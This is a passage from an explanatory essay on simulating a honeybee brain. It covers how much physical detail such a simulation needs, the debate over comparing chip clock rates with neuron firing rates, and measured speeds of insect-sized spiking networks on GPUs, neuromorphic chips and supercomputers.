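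Like a simpler simulation, an atomic simulation of a bee could reproduce only typical behaviour, not an exact history. In a liquid, tiny differences in the positions of atoms typically grow severalfold every picosecond or so. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so rounding errors alone would make the simulated atoms diverge completely from the real ones in well under a nanosecond, even if somebody had measured every atom perfectly at the start.

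An intermediate aim is to simulate an individual bee. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning of its species, from an emulation of one individual, which people who knew the original animal should be able to recognise. To simulate an individual bee, researchers would need to know its synapse strengths and anything else that stores its memories, but not which ion channels happened to open at random on a given day.

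### Evolution and Thompson's circuit

The best argument that the brain has no clean higher level of description is that nobody designed it. Engineers build chips in layers because they could not otherwise understand their designs. Evolution selects for whatever works, so the brain could depend on any physical effect, including one that a modeller would dismiss as irrelevant.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex showed that this can happen in electronics. He used a computerised form of natural selection to configure 100 cells of an FPGA chip to tell apart two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz. A program tested each candidate on the physical chip, kept the better ones and altered them at random. After several thousand generations, the circuit did the task almost perfectly, with no clock and fewer than 40 of the cells. A few of these cells had no connected path to the output, but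 the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well when he moved it to a different part of the chip. The circuit evidently relied on physical properties that a description of its gates and wires leaves out, so a simulation at that level would have failed.

Brains contain similar effects. In fruit flies, two smell neurons that share a hair on the antenna can inhibit each other without a synapse between them, apparently because the current through one changes the voltage around the other. A connectome would not show this interaction, but once researchers know about it, they can add it as a term in each neuron's equation.

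Thompson's circuit evolved on one chip in one laboratory, so evolution could exploit that chip's quirks. In later work, Thompson and Paul Layzell tested each candidate on several chips under different conditions, and the resulting circuit worked across all of them. The evolution of bees was more like this second experiment, because every bee grows a new brain from different molecules. Natural selection can therefore favour genes that rely on anything bees share, such as the properties of an ion channel or the way a chemical spreads through tissue, but not genes that rely on the accidental positions of one brain's atoms. The argument from evolution is thus a good reason to expect surprises at the levels between neurons and atoms, but a poor reason to simulate the atoms themselves.

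### Heat and changing temperature

Thermal noise is another reason to think that single atoms do not matter. Molecules in warm water collide so often that a molecule's motion has almost no relation to its motion a few picoseconds earlier, and a spike lasts hundreds of millions of times as long as that. Anything that influences behaviour over milliseconds or longer must therefore survive these collisions, as a voltage, a concentration or the shape of a protein can. This suggests that a simulation can leave out the exact positions of atoms, but it does not show how many of the more stable quantities the simulation must include.

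Animals also keep functioning when their chemistry changes. In Hodgkin and Huxley's model, ion channel gates work about three times as fast for every 10 °C of warming. Eve Marder's laboratory warmed the stomach circuits of crabs from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up roughly fourfold, but each neuron still fired at almost the same point in the cycle. Warming on this scale changes the motion of every atom and the rate of every reaction, so the order of firing cannot depend on exactly how any atom moves or how fast any reaction runs.

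At higher temperatures, the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals. Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can therefore differ in ways that appear only under stress, as with the 6502's unsupported instructions. A model that is good enough for a bee at normal temperatures might be wrong about an overheated one.

A system's robustness also doesn't show that a simulation can leave out the machinery that produces it. A house stays warm in winter because it has a thermostat, and a model of the house without one would get the temperature wrong. If, as Marblestone suspects, much of a neuron's molecular machinery exists to keep the circuit working, a short simulation under steady conditions could probably omit it, but a simulation of a bee's whole life might need it.

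### A test case: noise in thin axons

Thin axons are a problem for the argument from noise because the random behaviour of single molecules in them affects spikes. Many insect axons, including those of Kenyon cells, are only a few tenths of a micrometre thick.

In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated axons whose channels open and close at random. They sent the same input down a simulated squid axon 60 times. In an axon 0.2 micrometres thick, random channel openings triggered about one extra spike per second, and fewer than 1 percent of spikes failed to arrive. Spike timing varied by about 0.38 milliseconds (one standard deviation) where the spikes began and by 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres. By then, the spikes carried about a quarter less information than at the start. Axons thicker than 0.5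 micrometres were reliable.

Spikes also vary in shape. In *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, Neishabouri and Faisal (2014) simulated this variation in several kinds of axon. Wider or taller spikes let more calcium into the end of the axon, which changes how much transmitter it releases. They concluded that in mammalian axons 0.2 micrometres thick, channel noise alone could explain half of the variation in how strongly the next cell responds.

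Even a point-neuron model, which has no ion channels, can imitate much of this variation with random numbers. Most connections in a bee's brain are shorter than 2 millimetres. Over 2 millimetres, the squid axon adds about 0.46 milliseconds of variation, if this is independent of the variation at the start (0.6² − 0.38² ≈ 0.46²). The model can imitate this by delaying each spike by a random amount. If it also varies the strength of every synaptic event, at about 10 FLOP per random number, Shor's central estimate rises only from 1.3 × 10¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

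Faisal and Laughlin found one effect that is harder to imitate. Across repeated runs, the arrival times of some spikes split into separate groups several milliseconds apart, depending on which spikes came before them. Independent random delays would not reproduce this, so the model would need at least one more variable per axon to represent the effects of recent activity.

Researchers would also have to measure the noise in real bee neurons. An extra spike every second, as in the squid model, would be about ten times the resting rate of the locust Kenyon cells discussed earlier. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that compartments less than 5 micrometres in diameter fired more than 10 times a second without any input. Real Kenyon cells probably have channels or shapes that keep this noise down, so researchers cannot simply use the figures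 from squid and rodent models in a model of a bee.

### Finding the right level

Even if a bee's brain has a clean higher level, researchers still have to find it. Jonas and Kording tested how well the usual methods of neuroscience could find such a level in the 6502 chip, where it was already known. They treated the Visual6502 simulation as the animal and three games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

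The researchers first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all the games from starting. The remaining 385 transistors were each needed for only some of the games. These transistors carry out simple general functions, such as part of an addition, but a careless researcher might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

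Several other methods produced results surprisingly similar to those from brains. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Different regions of the chip had their own rhythms. A statistical method for estimating how regions influence one another correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction. A model that produces realistic-looking brain activity may therefore still describe the brain at the wrong level.

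*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis as successive simplifications of one system. The lowest level includes every physical detail. The next groups all physical systems that run the same algorithm, and the highest groups all algorithms that compute the same function. In these terms, Jonas and Kording had nearly complete data on the chip's physical workings, but the methods they used did not get them from there to the algorithm.

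Jonas and Kording could still simulate the 6502 chip perfectly from its wiring. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's view that emulating a system requires knowing its parts and how they interact, but much less understanding of the whole. However, the 6502 has only one type of transistor, and engineers know exactly how it responds, whereas neurons come in many types, behave partly at random and have far more inputs. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains.

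Simulating a system without knowing its higher-level rules also takes more computation. The transistor simulation was too slow to play the games for any reasonable length of time, while an instruction-level emulator can run them faster than the original hardware. If researchers cannot find the higher-level rules of a bee's brain, they may have to simulate it in more detail than necessary.

Researchers could test for closure by putting a circuit into the same higher-level state several times, with different lower-level details, and checking whether what happens next differs by more than chance. This would be difficult in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy of collecting data on activity, wiring and molecules from the same individual roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Modellers could then build a detailed model and remove one feature at a time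 until its predictions got worse. They would have to repeat this under many conditions, because a feature that makes no difference in a resting animal might matter when the animal learns or overheats.

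## What clock rates and transistor counts show

Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and a large chip has more transistors than a bee's brain has synapses. These popular comparisons don't show whether the chip can simulate the brain, because they don't specify the level of detail to simulate.

### The clock-rate argument

The best-known comparison of speeds is about human brains. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike. With a billion operations per second, the division is:

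10⁹ operations per second ÷ 10³ operations per spike = 10⁶ spikes per second

10⁶ ÷ 10² spikes per second in a fast neuron = 10⁴

They conclude that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times as fast as a human, even with today's hardware.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website, explains that the 1,000 operations happen in series, each depending on the one before. Its example is a set of hundreds of transistors that store the strength of a spike and change 1,000 times as the spike travels. This count covers passing the spike on, but not deciding whether the neuron fires. The page says it would be surprising if that decision took well over 1,000 serial steps on circuits built for the purpose. It also says that it is not estimating what it takes to simulate a neuron down to its neurotransmitters, let alone its atoms.

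A simulation also has to follow each neuron's voltage between spikes, usually in millisecond steps. It therefore needs about 1,000 updates per second where the book counts 100 spikes, which cuts the advantage from a factor of 10,000 to 1,000. The advantage disappears when simulating atoms, because each millisecond takes 5 × 10¹¹ sequential steps, far more than the number of clock cycles a chip completes in that time. The clock-rate argument works only if a fairly high-level description of the brain is enough.

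### Erdil's objection

Yudkowsky had used the same comparison for years before the book. The AI researcher Ege Erdil criticised it in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), arguing that a chip finishes nothing useful in one clock cycle.

His example was the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that runs at up to 1.41 GHz. Reading a number from its nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next cache takes 200 to 350. Because of these delays and the time needed to start a program on the chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that AI models use most, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

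A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, and producing it takes a long chain of matrix multiplications. Erdil assumed 200 of them:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That is 50 tokens, or roughly 20 words, per second. A fast typist writes about one word per second, so the machine is about 20 times as fast on this task, although the raw clock rates differ by a factor of ten million.

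The 20 milliseconds is a latency, the time one chain of dependent steps takes. Throughput is the amount of computation done per second. A chip can have long latency and high throughput because it can work on many people's texts during the same 20 milliseconds. Erdil thinks throughput is usually the better guide to what a machine can do.

One commenter replied that Erdil's objection also applies to brains, since a neuron doesn't finish a useful thought between two spikes. Erdil agreed and took this as another reason not to compare the two rates.

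His 20 milliseconds is also longer than the hardware requires. He assumes multiplications large enough to use the chip efficiently, as a company serving many customers would want. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, although a large model could not fit its work into multiplications that small on one chip.

### How fast chips are now

The fixed delays have hardly changed. In *ForgeMegakernel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of about 4.6 microseconds for each separate program started on the newer H100 chip. Standard software starts between 280 and 448 programs per token. The team had an AI agent merge them into a single program, which adds only 9.3 microseconds per token. Most of the remaining time is spent reading the model from memory, while the arithmetic units sit idle.

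Dividing the model among several chips shortens the reading, but the chips then have to exchange results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the time per token:

latency = k × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + M/N

N is the number of chips, k is the number of times in a row they have to combine results, and M is the time one chip would take to read the whole model. For Llama 3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), k is 128 and M is about 4.8 milliseconds on an H100. With 11 chips, combining results takes about 0.6 milliseconds and reading the model takes 0.4. With 100 chips, reading takes almost no time, but combining results takes 2.3 milliseconds. The larger machine is therefore less than half as fast, though its throughput could still be much higher.

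Some companies have cut the delays by redesigning the chip. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, with memory right beside the arithmetic units. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Cerebras hardware runs one of OpenAI's large models at up to 750 tokens per second. The start-up Taalas went further and built a small model permanently into a chip's circuits. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the company's figure of almost 17,000 tokens per second for one user.

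| Hardware | Model | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| A100, estimate by Erdil | typical large model, 2024 | 20 ms |
| One H100, measured by Li and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 5.6 ms |
| Eleven H100s, theoretical best by Erdil | 8 billion parameters | 1.0 ms |
| Cerebras, reported by Er | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3 ms |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion parameters | 0.06 ms |

The models differ in size, so the table is only a rough comparison, but the Cerebras system is about 15 times as fast as Erdil's estimate even when running a leading model. In *LLMs can be faster*, Gwern takes chips like these as a reminder that no law of nature ties an AI's speed to a human's. Even the Taalas chip takes 59 microseconds per token, which is 59,000 ticks of a 1 GHz clock. Erdil was right that clock rates are a poor guide to speed, although his 20-millisecond estimate is now out of date.

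### Steps in series and total work

The argument started again when the book came out. In September 2025, the AI safety researcher Max Harms asked on the forum LessWrong why critics had called the passage on transistors an "egregious error" (*Max Harms's Shortform*).

The critics mainly objected that a spike involves far more computation than 1,000 transistor operations. One commenter would not rule out billions. Another suggested that the biological equivalent of a transistor switching is a protein binding to something, which is a much smaller event than a spike.

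Harms replied that the total amount of work determines how large a machine has to be, while its top speed depends on how many steps have to happen one after another. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs. A machine with one adding circuit has to do 999 additions in a row. A machine with 500 circuits can add the inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, completing the same 999 additions in ten rounds.

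Another reply suggested that the critics had misread "transistor operations", and that the book meant clock cycles. Any number of transistors can switch during one cycle, so a limit of 1,000 cycles per spike restricts only how many operations can run one after another. On some chips a multiplication takes around eight cycles, so about 125 multiplications can run in series per spike, which is plenty for a point neuron.

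People also disagreed about what "modern hardware" meant. One commenter thought the claim was reasonable for modern transistors but obviously wrong for the AI chips people build from them. This seems to me the fairest reading. Both sides are partly right, because a machine with enough parallel circuits might reach the book's speeds, but an H100 does not.

### Checking the case of 7,000 neurons

One commenter in the discussion tried to show how slow a real chip would be, using the example of 7,000 neurons that all connect to one another. The commenter estimated that simulating one step of their activity would take about 700 billion FLOP. An H100 takes about a millisecond, or more than a million clock cycles, to do that many operations.

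That figure is 7,000 times too high. The strengths of the connections form a table, or matrix, of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers, but the neurons' activity is a single list of 7,000. One step multiplies the matrix by the list:

2 × 7,000² ≈ 10⁸ FLOP

The comment instead multiplied the matrix by a second matrix of the same size:

2 × 7,000³ ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP

Another commenter spotted the mistake. The corrected step is about 34 times as fast as the original comment implied, not 7,000 times, because the chip has to read 49 million connection strengths from memory as well as do the arithmetic. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the arithmetic for one step takes a tenth of a microsecond. Reading the connection strengths, at two bytes each, takes about 29 microseconds at the H100's full memory speed of 3,350 gigabytes per second.

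The larger calculation corresponds to advancing 7,000 copies of the network at once, each with the same wiring but different activity, in about 0.7 milliseconds. The time per copy is only a tenth of a microsecond because the chip reads each connection strength once and uses it 7,000 times. Advancing a single bee's network would take about 29 microseconds, but simulating thousands of identically wired bees together could bring the time per bee closer to a tenth of a microsecond.

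### The argument from power

The commenter Max H defended the book's conclusion by comparing power density, the power used per unit of volume. This persuaded a critic who had called the claim "utterly false" to withdraw the objection. The same argument appeared under Erdil's post, with figures. A fast processor uses about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. A human brain uses about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. On this view, evolution kept brains slow to save energy, and a chip that could run the same algorithm could run it much faster.

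Those figures give a ratio of 100,000, although the later discussion put it at about 10,000. Neither number is a ratio of speeds, because chips may also use more energy for the same work. Erdil treats the human brain as having roughly the same computing power as an H100, but the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. If so, the chip uses 35 times as much energy per operation, and its advantage shrinks from 100,000 to about 3,000. Power density also doesn't measure how long the chip waits for data. The comparison is a reasonable argument that brains are far from the physical limits on speed, but a weak argument for any particular multiple.

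### A bee on a fast chip

A bee simulation only has to run in real time, so a chip can use its speed to make up for having fewer circuits than the brain has neurons. One fast circuit can update a neuron, move on to others, and return to the first a millisecond later.

The clock of a 1 GHz processor core ticks ten million times as fast as a quick neuron fires, but simulating the bee's million neurons uses up that advantage. The core has a million cycles per millisecond, or one per neuron. If the average synapse receives one spike per second, the core also has about one cycle per synaptic event. That is too few, because Izhikevich's point neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, and Shor's central estimate is 10 FLOP for each of 300 million synaptic events per second. Together, the neurons and synapses need 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so a core that did one FLOP per cycle would take 16 seconds to simulate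 one second.

The number of cores needed for the neurons in real time is:

cores = neurons × updates per second × cycles per update ÷ clock rate

At 13 cycles per update, the neurons need 13 cores and the synapses need another three. If each update took 1,000 cycles, the neurons would need 1,000 cores. The RTX 5090 desktop card has 21,760 simple cores running at about 2.4 GHz. Each core would simulate 46 neurons and have about 52,000 cycles available for each neuron every millisecond.

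Those cycles are useful only if the data arrive in time. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) tested two Nvidia chips and found that their larger caches hold about 30 and 60 megabytes. The state of a million point neurons takes about 20 megabytes, which would fit in either cache. The synapses take 4 to 8 gigabytes, so the chip would have to read most of them from its slower main memory.

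Suppose each read from main memory takes a microsecond. A core that waited for each of the bee brain's 300 million synaptic events per second in turn would spend 300 seconds waiting for each second of bee activity. GPUs avoid this by requesting other data while they wait. To handle the events in real time, a GPU needs an average of 300 requests in progress at once, and a large one can manage thousands. A program can also store all the synapses of one neuron side by side, so that one read fetches several.

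This works because most of the events in one millisecond do not depend on one another. The milliseconds themselves must be simulated in order, so Erdil's fixed delays limit how fast the simulation can run. If each one-millisecond step started two programs, one to update the neurons and one to deliver the spikes, the delay measured by Li and colleagues would add about 9 microseconds per step. That is less than 1 percent of a millisecond, so it would hardly affect a simulation running in real time. But it would keep the simulation from running more than about 100 times as fast as a bee's brain, or about 10 times with steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

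Dividing the simulation among several chips adds another delay, because the chips must synchronise. Erdil's 2025 paper derives a more exact formula from Nvidia's software, which gives about 15 microseconds to combine results across eight GPUs in one machine. That is again small compared with a millisecond, so it leaves plenty of room for simulating a bee in real time. *LIMINAL* (2025), a model of how fast chips can run language models, likewise treats synchronisation as a basic limit alongside memory bandwidth and computing capacity. For a bee simulation, the delay becomes a serious obstacle only at speeds far above real time, such as simulating a year in an afternoon.

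A machine built only to simulate a bee brain could run much faster. A hardware engineer who commented on Erdil's post proposed giving every connection its own multiplier. An H100 can do about 280,000 multiplications at once, so a bee's billion synapses would need the multipliers of roughly 3,500 H100s. Erdil objected that the speed of light limits how often distant parts of a very large machine can stay in step, but 3,500 chips laid edge to edge would cover a square less than two metres wide, which light crosses in about 6 nanoseconds. Even if every step had to wait for one crossing, the limit would be about 160 million steps per second, or 160,000 times real time. Real circuits would be slower, and the engineer thought nobody would build such a machine because the same silicon is more profitable when many tasks share it.

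### Counting transistors

In *Bee-level intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire argued that it is fairer to compare a transistor with a synapse than with a neuron, because a transistor is so simple. A bee has about a billion synapses, and the latest iPhone at the time had 4.3 billion transistors. Lemire suspected that most computers already had far more computing power than a bee's brain.

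On that count, an H100 has 80 transistors for each of the bee's synapses. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) gives 4 trillion transistors for the Cerebras chip, or 4,000 per synapse.

The same transistor counts can also make the chips look far too small. A multiplier for 16-bit numbers takes about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or 20,000 transistors. Giving every synapse its own multiplier would take 250 times as many transistors as an H100 has, and five times as many as the Cerebras chip has.

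But many synapses can share one multiplier. At Shor's central rate, each synapse receives a spike about once every three seconds, so all the synapses in the bee's brain together receive 300 million spikes per second. A multiplier running at 1 GHz can start a billion multiplications per second, so it could do one for each spike and still be idle most of the time. A real simulation needs more arithmetic than that, but far fewer than a billion multipliers.

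Each synapse does need its own storage. Main memory uses about one transistor per bit, so a synapse stored in 32 bits needs about 32 transistors. These transistors are on separate memory chips and are not counted in the H100's 80 billion. The faster memory on the processor itself typically uses six transistors per bit, or 192 per synapse. Storing every synapse there would take more transistors than the H100 has, so its caches can hold only a small part of the network. The Cerebras chip has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, enough for all the synapses several times over, and 900,000 cores, or nearly one per neuron.

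The Taalas chip has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion parameters, or fewer than seven per parameter, yet it uses every parameter for every token. At that ratio, a bee's billion synapses would need fewer than 7 billion transistors. But the chip's connections are permanent, and a bee has to learn which flowers have nectar. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their imagined hard-wired brain could not learn either.

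A measure that included speed would be better than a transistor count alone, but multiplying transistors by clock rate overstates a chip's capacity. By that measure, the H100's transistors could together switch more than 200 billion times for each spike that arrives at a synapse in a bee's brain. In practice, most transistors are idle at any moment, and many of the rest are moving data or controlling the chip's operation instead of doing arithmetic.

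AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* suggests counting how many connections in a brain carry a signal each second. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. At Shor's central rate, a bee's brain comes to 3 × 10⁸ TEPS. If the desktop card read eight bytes per synapse at its full memory speed, it could reach about 2 × 10¹¹, more than 700 times as many. Reads scattered across memory are slower, by an amount that depends on how the network is wired and stored.

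## How fast insect-sized networks run on real machines

The estimates so far come from the rated speeds of chips. Several groups have also built spiking networks about the size of an insect's brain and timed them. They usually report a real-time factor, which is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity. A factor of 1 is real time, and a smaller number is faster. The factor excludes the time needed to build the network beforehand, which can be several minutes.

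### The Green Brain Project

The most direct attempt to simulate a bee brain was the Green Brain Project, in which the universities of Sheffield and Sussex set out to model a honeybee's brain and use it to control a flying robot. The University of Sheffield describes models of the basic processes of vision and smell, built from point neurons that used either Izhikevich's equations or a simple leaky voltage.

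The robot's simulated brain had to run in real time, so the project used GPUs. In *Super-computing, graphics cards, brains and bees*, Nowotny (2014) describes GeNN, a program his group at Sussex wrote to turn a description of a network into efficient code for a particular GPU. GeNN ran simulations 10 to 500 times as fast as a single core of an ordinary processor, depending on the model and the GPU.

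Yavuz, Maul and Nowotny (2015), in *Spiking neural network model of reinforcement learning in the honeybee*, used GeNN to simulate the bee's smell pathway, from the antennal lobe through the Kenyon cells to the neurons that make the bee extend its tongue. A single reward signal represented the neuron VUMmx1. The GPUs of the time could simulate tens of thousands of these neurons in real time, a few percent of the neurons in a bee's brain, as long as few of them fired at once. The model included synaptic learning, which most of the larger networks below lack.

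### Bigger networks on one card

In 2023 benchmarks, the simulator GeNN ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. One network ran in real time with up to 102,000 point neurons. That is about a tenth as many neurons as a bee has, but each connected to about 30 percent of the others, so the network had 3.2 billion synapses, at least three times as many as a bee. A less active network reached 160,000 neurons and 7.9 billion synapses. When the synapses had varied time constants, the limit fell to 47,400 neurons and 0.7 billion synapses. NEST, an older simulator for ordinary processors, reached 15,000 neurons in real time on a 24-core machine.

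The same card could also run a network of 3.5 million neurons and more than 3 trillion synapses, though much slower than real time. It has far too little memory to store that many connections, so GeNN generated them from random seeds each time a neuron fired and discarded them afterwards. With 50,000 neurons, this made the simulation about five times slower than storing the connections.

James Knight and Thomas Nowotny used this method to simulate the visual cortex of a macaque monkey on a single TITAN RTX, a desktop card from 2018. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* gives the model's size as 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, many more of each than a bee has. Each second of activity took 7.7 or 8.4 minutes to compute, depending on the state of the network. That was 35 percent less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer took,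 although a newer supercomputer was about 15 times as fast as the card.

The method would not work for a real bee, because it redraws the same connections from a seed, which is possible only if they follow statistical rules. A bee's actual wiring would have to be stored, but at 4 to 8 gigabytes it would fit on the card.

### The race to simulate a piece of cortex

These runs are hard to compare because every group used a different network. The nearest thing to a standard test is a 2014 model of all the neurons under one square millimetre of mammalian cortex. It has about 80,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, and needs time steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how quickly the model has run on different machines.

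At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. By 2018 it took 1.8 seconds on a single GPU, and by 2023 it took 0.27 seconds using GeNN on an RTX 4090, a desktop card one generation older than the RTX 5090. The fastest run of the full model took 0.05 seconds on 35 FPGAs (reconfigurable chips), 20 times faster than real time.

Some groups used neuromorphic hardware, which is designed for spiking networks and usually consists of many small processors, each with its own memory. In 2018, SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester, took 20 seconds to simulate one second of the model's activity. A year later it ran the model in real time, with the same type of chip but better software and twice as many boards. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit. It runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but so far only with a reduced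 version of the model, because the full version has more synapses than the hardware supports.

### A fly's brain on neuromorphic chips

These cortical models have regular wiring drawn from statistics. Wang, Theilman and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that a real connectome is harder to fit onto a chip (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025). They simulated the fruit fly's mapped brain, with 140,000 point neurons and 50 million synapses, on Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips. Merging the synapses between each pair of neurons left 15 million connections.

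Most fly neurons have few inputs, but one has 10,356, and each core on the chip has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. The team rounded the connection strengths and let inputs of equal strength share an entry in memory, which cut the largest number of entries for one neuron to 165. The whole brain then fitted on 12 chips. But inputs can share an entry only if their strengths never change, so this simulated brain cannot learn.

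In one test, the team stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. The standard software took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of activity, and the Loihi chips took 0.054 seconds. Only a few hundred neurons responded, so the chips had few spikes to process. When every neuron fired once a second, the chips took 0.28 seconds. At 10 spikes per second, they took 1.7 seconds, which is slower than real time.

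An ordinary GPU can probably run the fly model in real time too. The model has less than twice as many neurons as the piece of cortex and far fewer connections, so an RTX 4090 should need about half a second at most to simulate one second of activity.

Manufacturers' figures for neuromorphic machines can be misleading because they give the largest number of neurons the hardware could hold. Sandia Labs' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes Hala Point, which has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons. That is about a million neurons per chip, but Wang and colleagues fitted only about 11,500 of the fly's neurons on each. If a bee's brain packed as loosely, Hala Point would have room for 13 million neurons but only about 1.4 billion connections, just enough for one bee brain.

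Sandia also has a SpiNNaker 2 machine with 24 boards and a stated capacity of 175 million neurons. Its first uses have been numerical problems such as heat flow, so there is no measured speed for a brain model. The older SpiNNaker needed 12 boards for the piece of cortex, so a million neurons of the same kind would need 150 boards. If the new chips are ten times as dense, as Senk and colleagues expect, 15 boards would be enough. FPGAs are also catching up in network size, and *FPGAFly* (2026) puts a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single FPGA.

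### Detailed neurons on Fugaku

The largest simulation with compartmental neurons is a model of the whole mouse cortex, which a Japanese and American team ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire (2025) reports that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, said that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

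The neurons were simpler than the number of compartments suggests. According to the page for the team's simulator, Neulite, they were "perisomatic" models. These have active ion channels only around the cell body, and their branches conduct current passively. They leave out the spikes within branches that made pyramidal cells so hard for a deep network to copy. The model also had no learning and no slower chemical signals.

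An earlier simulation on the same machine came closer to a bee brain. Higuchi, Kazawa and colleagues (2022), in *High performance, large-scale multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley simulation*, modeled a fruit fly brain with compartmental neurons based on the shapes of real cells. At rest, the model ran in "near real-time" on 480,000 of Fugaku's 7.6 million cores.

The table collects the measured speeds, along with the human-sized network that Fudan University ran in 2024.

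| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Seconds of computing per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honeybee, for reference** | **1 million** | **up to 1 billion** | – | – | **1 = real time** |
| Bee smell pathway | tens of thousands | – | point | one GPU, about 2015 | 1 |
| Clustered network | 102,000 | 3.2 billion | point | RTX A6000 | 1 |
| Less active network | 160,000 | 7.9 billion | point | RTX A6000 | 1 |
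| Macaque visual cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | point | TITAN RTX | 460–500 |
| Piece of cortex | 80,000 | 300 million | point | RTX 4090 | 0.27 |
| Piece of cortex | 80,000 | 300 million | point | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1 |
| Piece of cortex | 80,000 | 300 million | point | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 |
| Fly brain, sugar test | 140,000 | 50 million | point | standard software | 4.4 |
| Fly brain, sugar test | 140,000 | 50 million | point | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.054 |
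| Human-sized network | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 14,012 GPUs | 120 |
| Fly brain at rest | – | – | compartmental | 480,000 Fugaku cores | about 1 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | compartmental | nearly all of Fugaku | 32 |

### Why real simulations fall short of the budget

In measured runs, simulations are far slower than the chips' rated speeds would allow. In the piece of cortex, about 960 million spikes arrive at synapses each second. If each arrival takes 10 FLOP and each neuron takes 5 FLOP per step, simulating one second takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The RTX 4090 is rated at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so this should take 0.17 milliseconds, but it took 270 milliseconds, about 1,600 times as long.

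Much of the difference comes from fixed delays in starting programs on the GPU. GeNN starts four programs for every step of this model, and Senk and colleagues cite a minimum delay of 2.5 microseconds for each. With 10,000 steps per simulated second, the delays add up to at least a tenth of a second, not counting the time spent on arithmetic.

Memory access takes up much of the rest. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, explain the problem for a network of 86 billion point neurons that they ran on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. A program can store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together and read them quickly. But the neurons those synapses lead to are scattered through memory, and the processor does only a little arithmetic for each one it looks up. Memory delivers data in blocks, so most of the data fetched in these lookups goes unused.

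The GPU benchmarks show the effect of wiring. In the clustered network with 80,500 neurons, the older RTX A6000 handled about 24 billion synaptic events per second of computing, while the RTX 4090 handled 3.5 billion in the piece of cortex. Each spike in the clustered network went to about 25,000 synapses, so the card could process many at once and the fixed delays mattered less. In the piece of cortex, each spike went to about 3,900. A bee's neurons average at most 1,000 synapses each, which makes its brain hard for a GPU to simulate efficiently.

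Parallel processors can also interfere with each other. If two spikes reach a neuron in the same step, two processors may change its input at once, and one change can be lost. The usual solution is to make one processor wait. Feng and colleagues instead assigned each neuron to a single processor, the only one that could change it.

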